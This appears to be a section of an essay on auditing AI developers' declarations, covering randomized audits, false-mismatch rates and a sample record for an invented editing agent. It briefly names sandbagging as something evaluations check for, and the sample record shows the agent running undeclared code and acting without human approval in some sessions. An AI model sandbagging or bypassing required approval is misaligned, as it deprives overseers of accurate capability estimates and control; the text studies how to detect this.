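The rules can be public, as SplitBench's grading code can be. The evaluator only has to hide the test questions and the random number used to pick systems for audit. Publishing a hash of that number before the draw lets developers check afterwards that the evaluator didn't single anyone out.

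### Secrecy, missed abilities and false accusations

Developers may object that measurement exposes trade secrets. Many of the replacements need only ordinary access to the service, including identity tests against an official API, cutoff estimates and calls to undeclared features. Training records and customer sessions are more sensitive. Under the strict default, a developer can keep its compute records private if it accepts the full suite. Evaluators also need to keep some test questions private, so a developer that insists on retaining every prompt may have to do without tests that use those questions.

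Measurements, like declarations, can miss abilities. If a score was still rising when the budget ran out, the selection rule should treat the system as more capable than its score indicates.

A more serious risk is accusing honest developers. Suppose an evaluator checks seven fields on each of 100 systems, and each check wrongly reports a mismatch 5% of the time. If every declaration is true, the evaluator should expect 35 mismatches. Repeating each failed check with new data would leave about two, but only if the errors are independent. They may not be, because a harmless system prompt that causes a false mismatch in an identity test will probably cause another when the test is repeated.

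When the two values don't match, the evaluator can immediately use the stricter one without finding the developer at fault. It should then repeat the check, ask the developer for an explanation, and publish the mismatch with the reply. A penalty should require evidence that the developer knew the truth.

This protection means the evaluator needs more audits for the same deterrence. If investigators can prove knowledge in only half of the cases an audit exposes, effective detection power falls from 0.7 to 0.35, and the number of audits needed rises from 10 to 20.

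### What should the record contain?

OpenAI recommends that an evaluation report state the claim it tests, the content of the tests, the exact system, the budget, the methods used to draw out the system's abilities, and the checks for problems such as contamination and sandbagging. The report should also show where each fact about the system came from. EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* describes a public database of results that records each published evaluation as a claim and shows missing values as blank instead of estimating them. The database keeps developers' results separate from outsiders' and provides a way to correct each record.

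Here is a record for an invented document-editing agent, released in June 2026:

| Field | Declared value | Measured value | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model X, version 2 | Consistent with version 2 | Identity test on 400 answers, before and after the evaluation |
| Knowledge cutoff | December 2025 | About February 2026 | Questions about dated events; the suite used only questions from July 2026 onwards |
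| Tools | Web search | Web search and running code | Tasks that need each tool; code ran in 10 of 10 trials |
| Maximum input | 128,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | One input at the limit and one above it |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.7 | Server log |
| Capability tier | Standard | Too close to the boundary to excuse | 45-question screen; estimate 0.2 below the boundary, margin 0.49 |
| Training compute | 9 × 10^24 operations | Not measured | Developer declined to share records; strict default applied |
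| Human approval | Every change | 182 of 200 sessions | Sessions chosen at random by the evaluator |

This agent would have received the standard suite for a supervised editing tool based on its declared values. Its measured values qualify it for the full suite for autonomous agents, because it can run code and sometimes works without approval. Either the screening result or the missing compute records would also have required the full suite. The record contains no reason for the differences. The developer may have switched on code execution after writing the description, and customers may have turned off the approval step.
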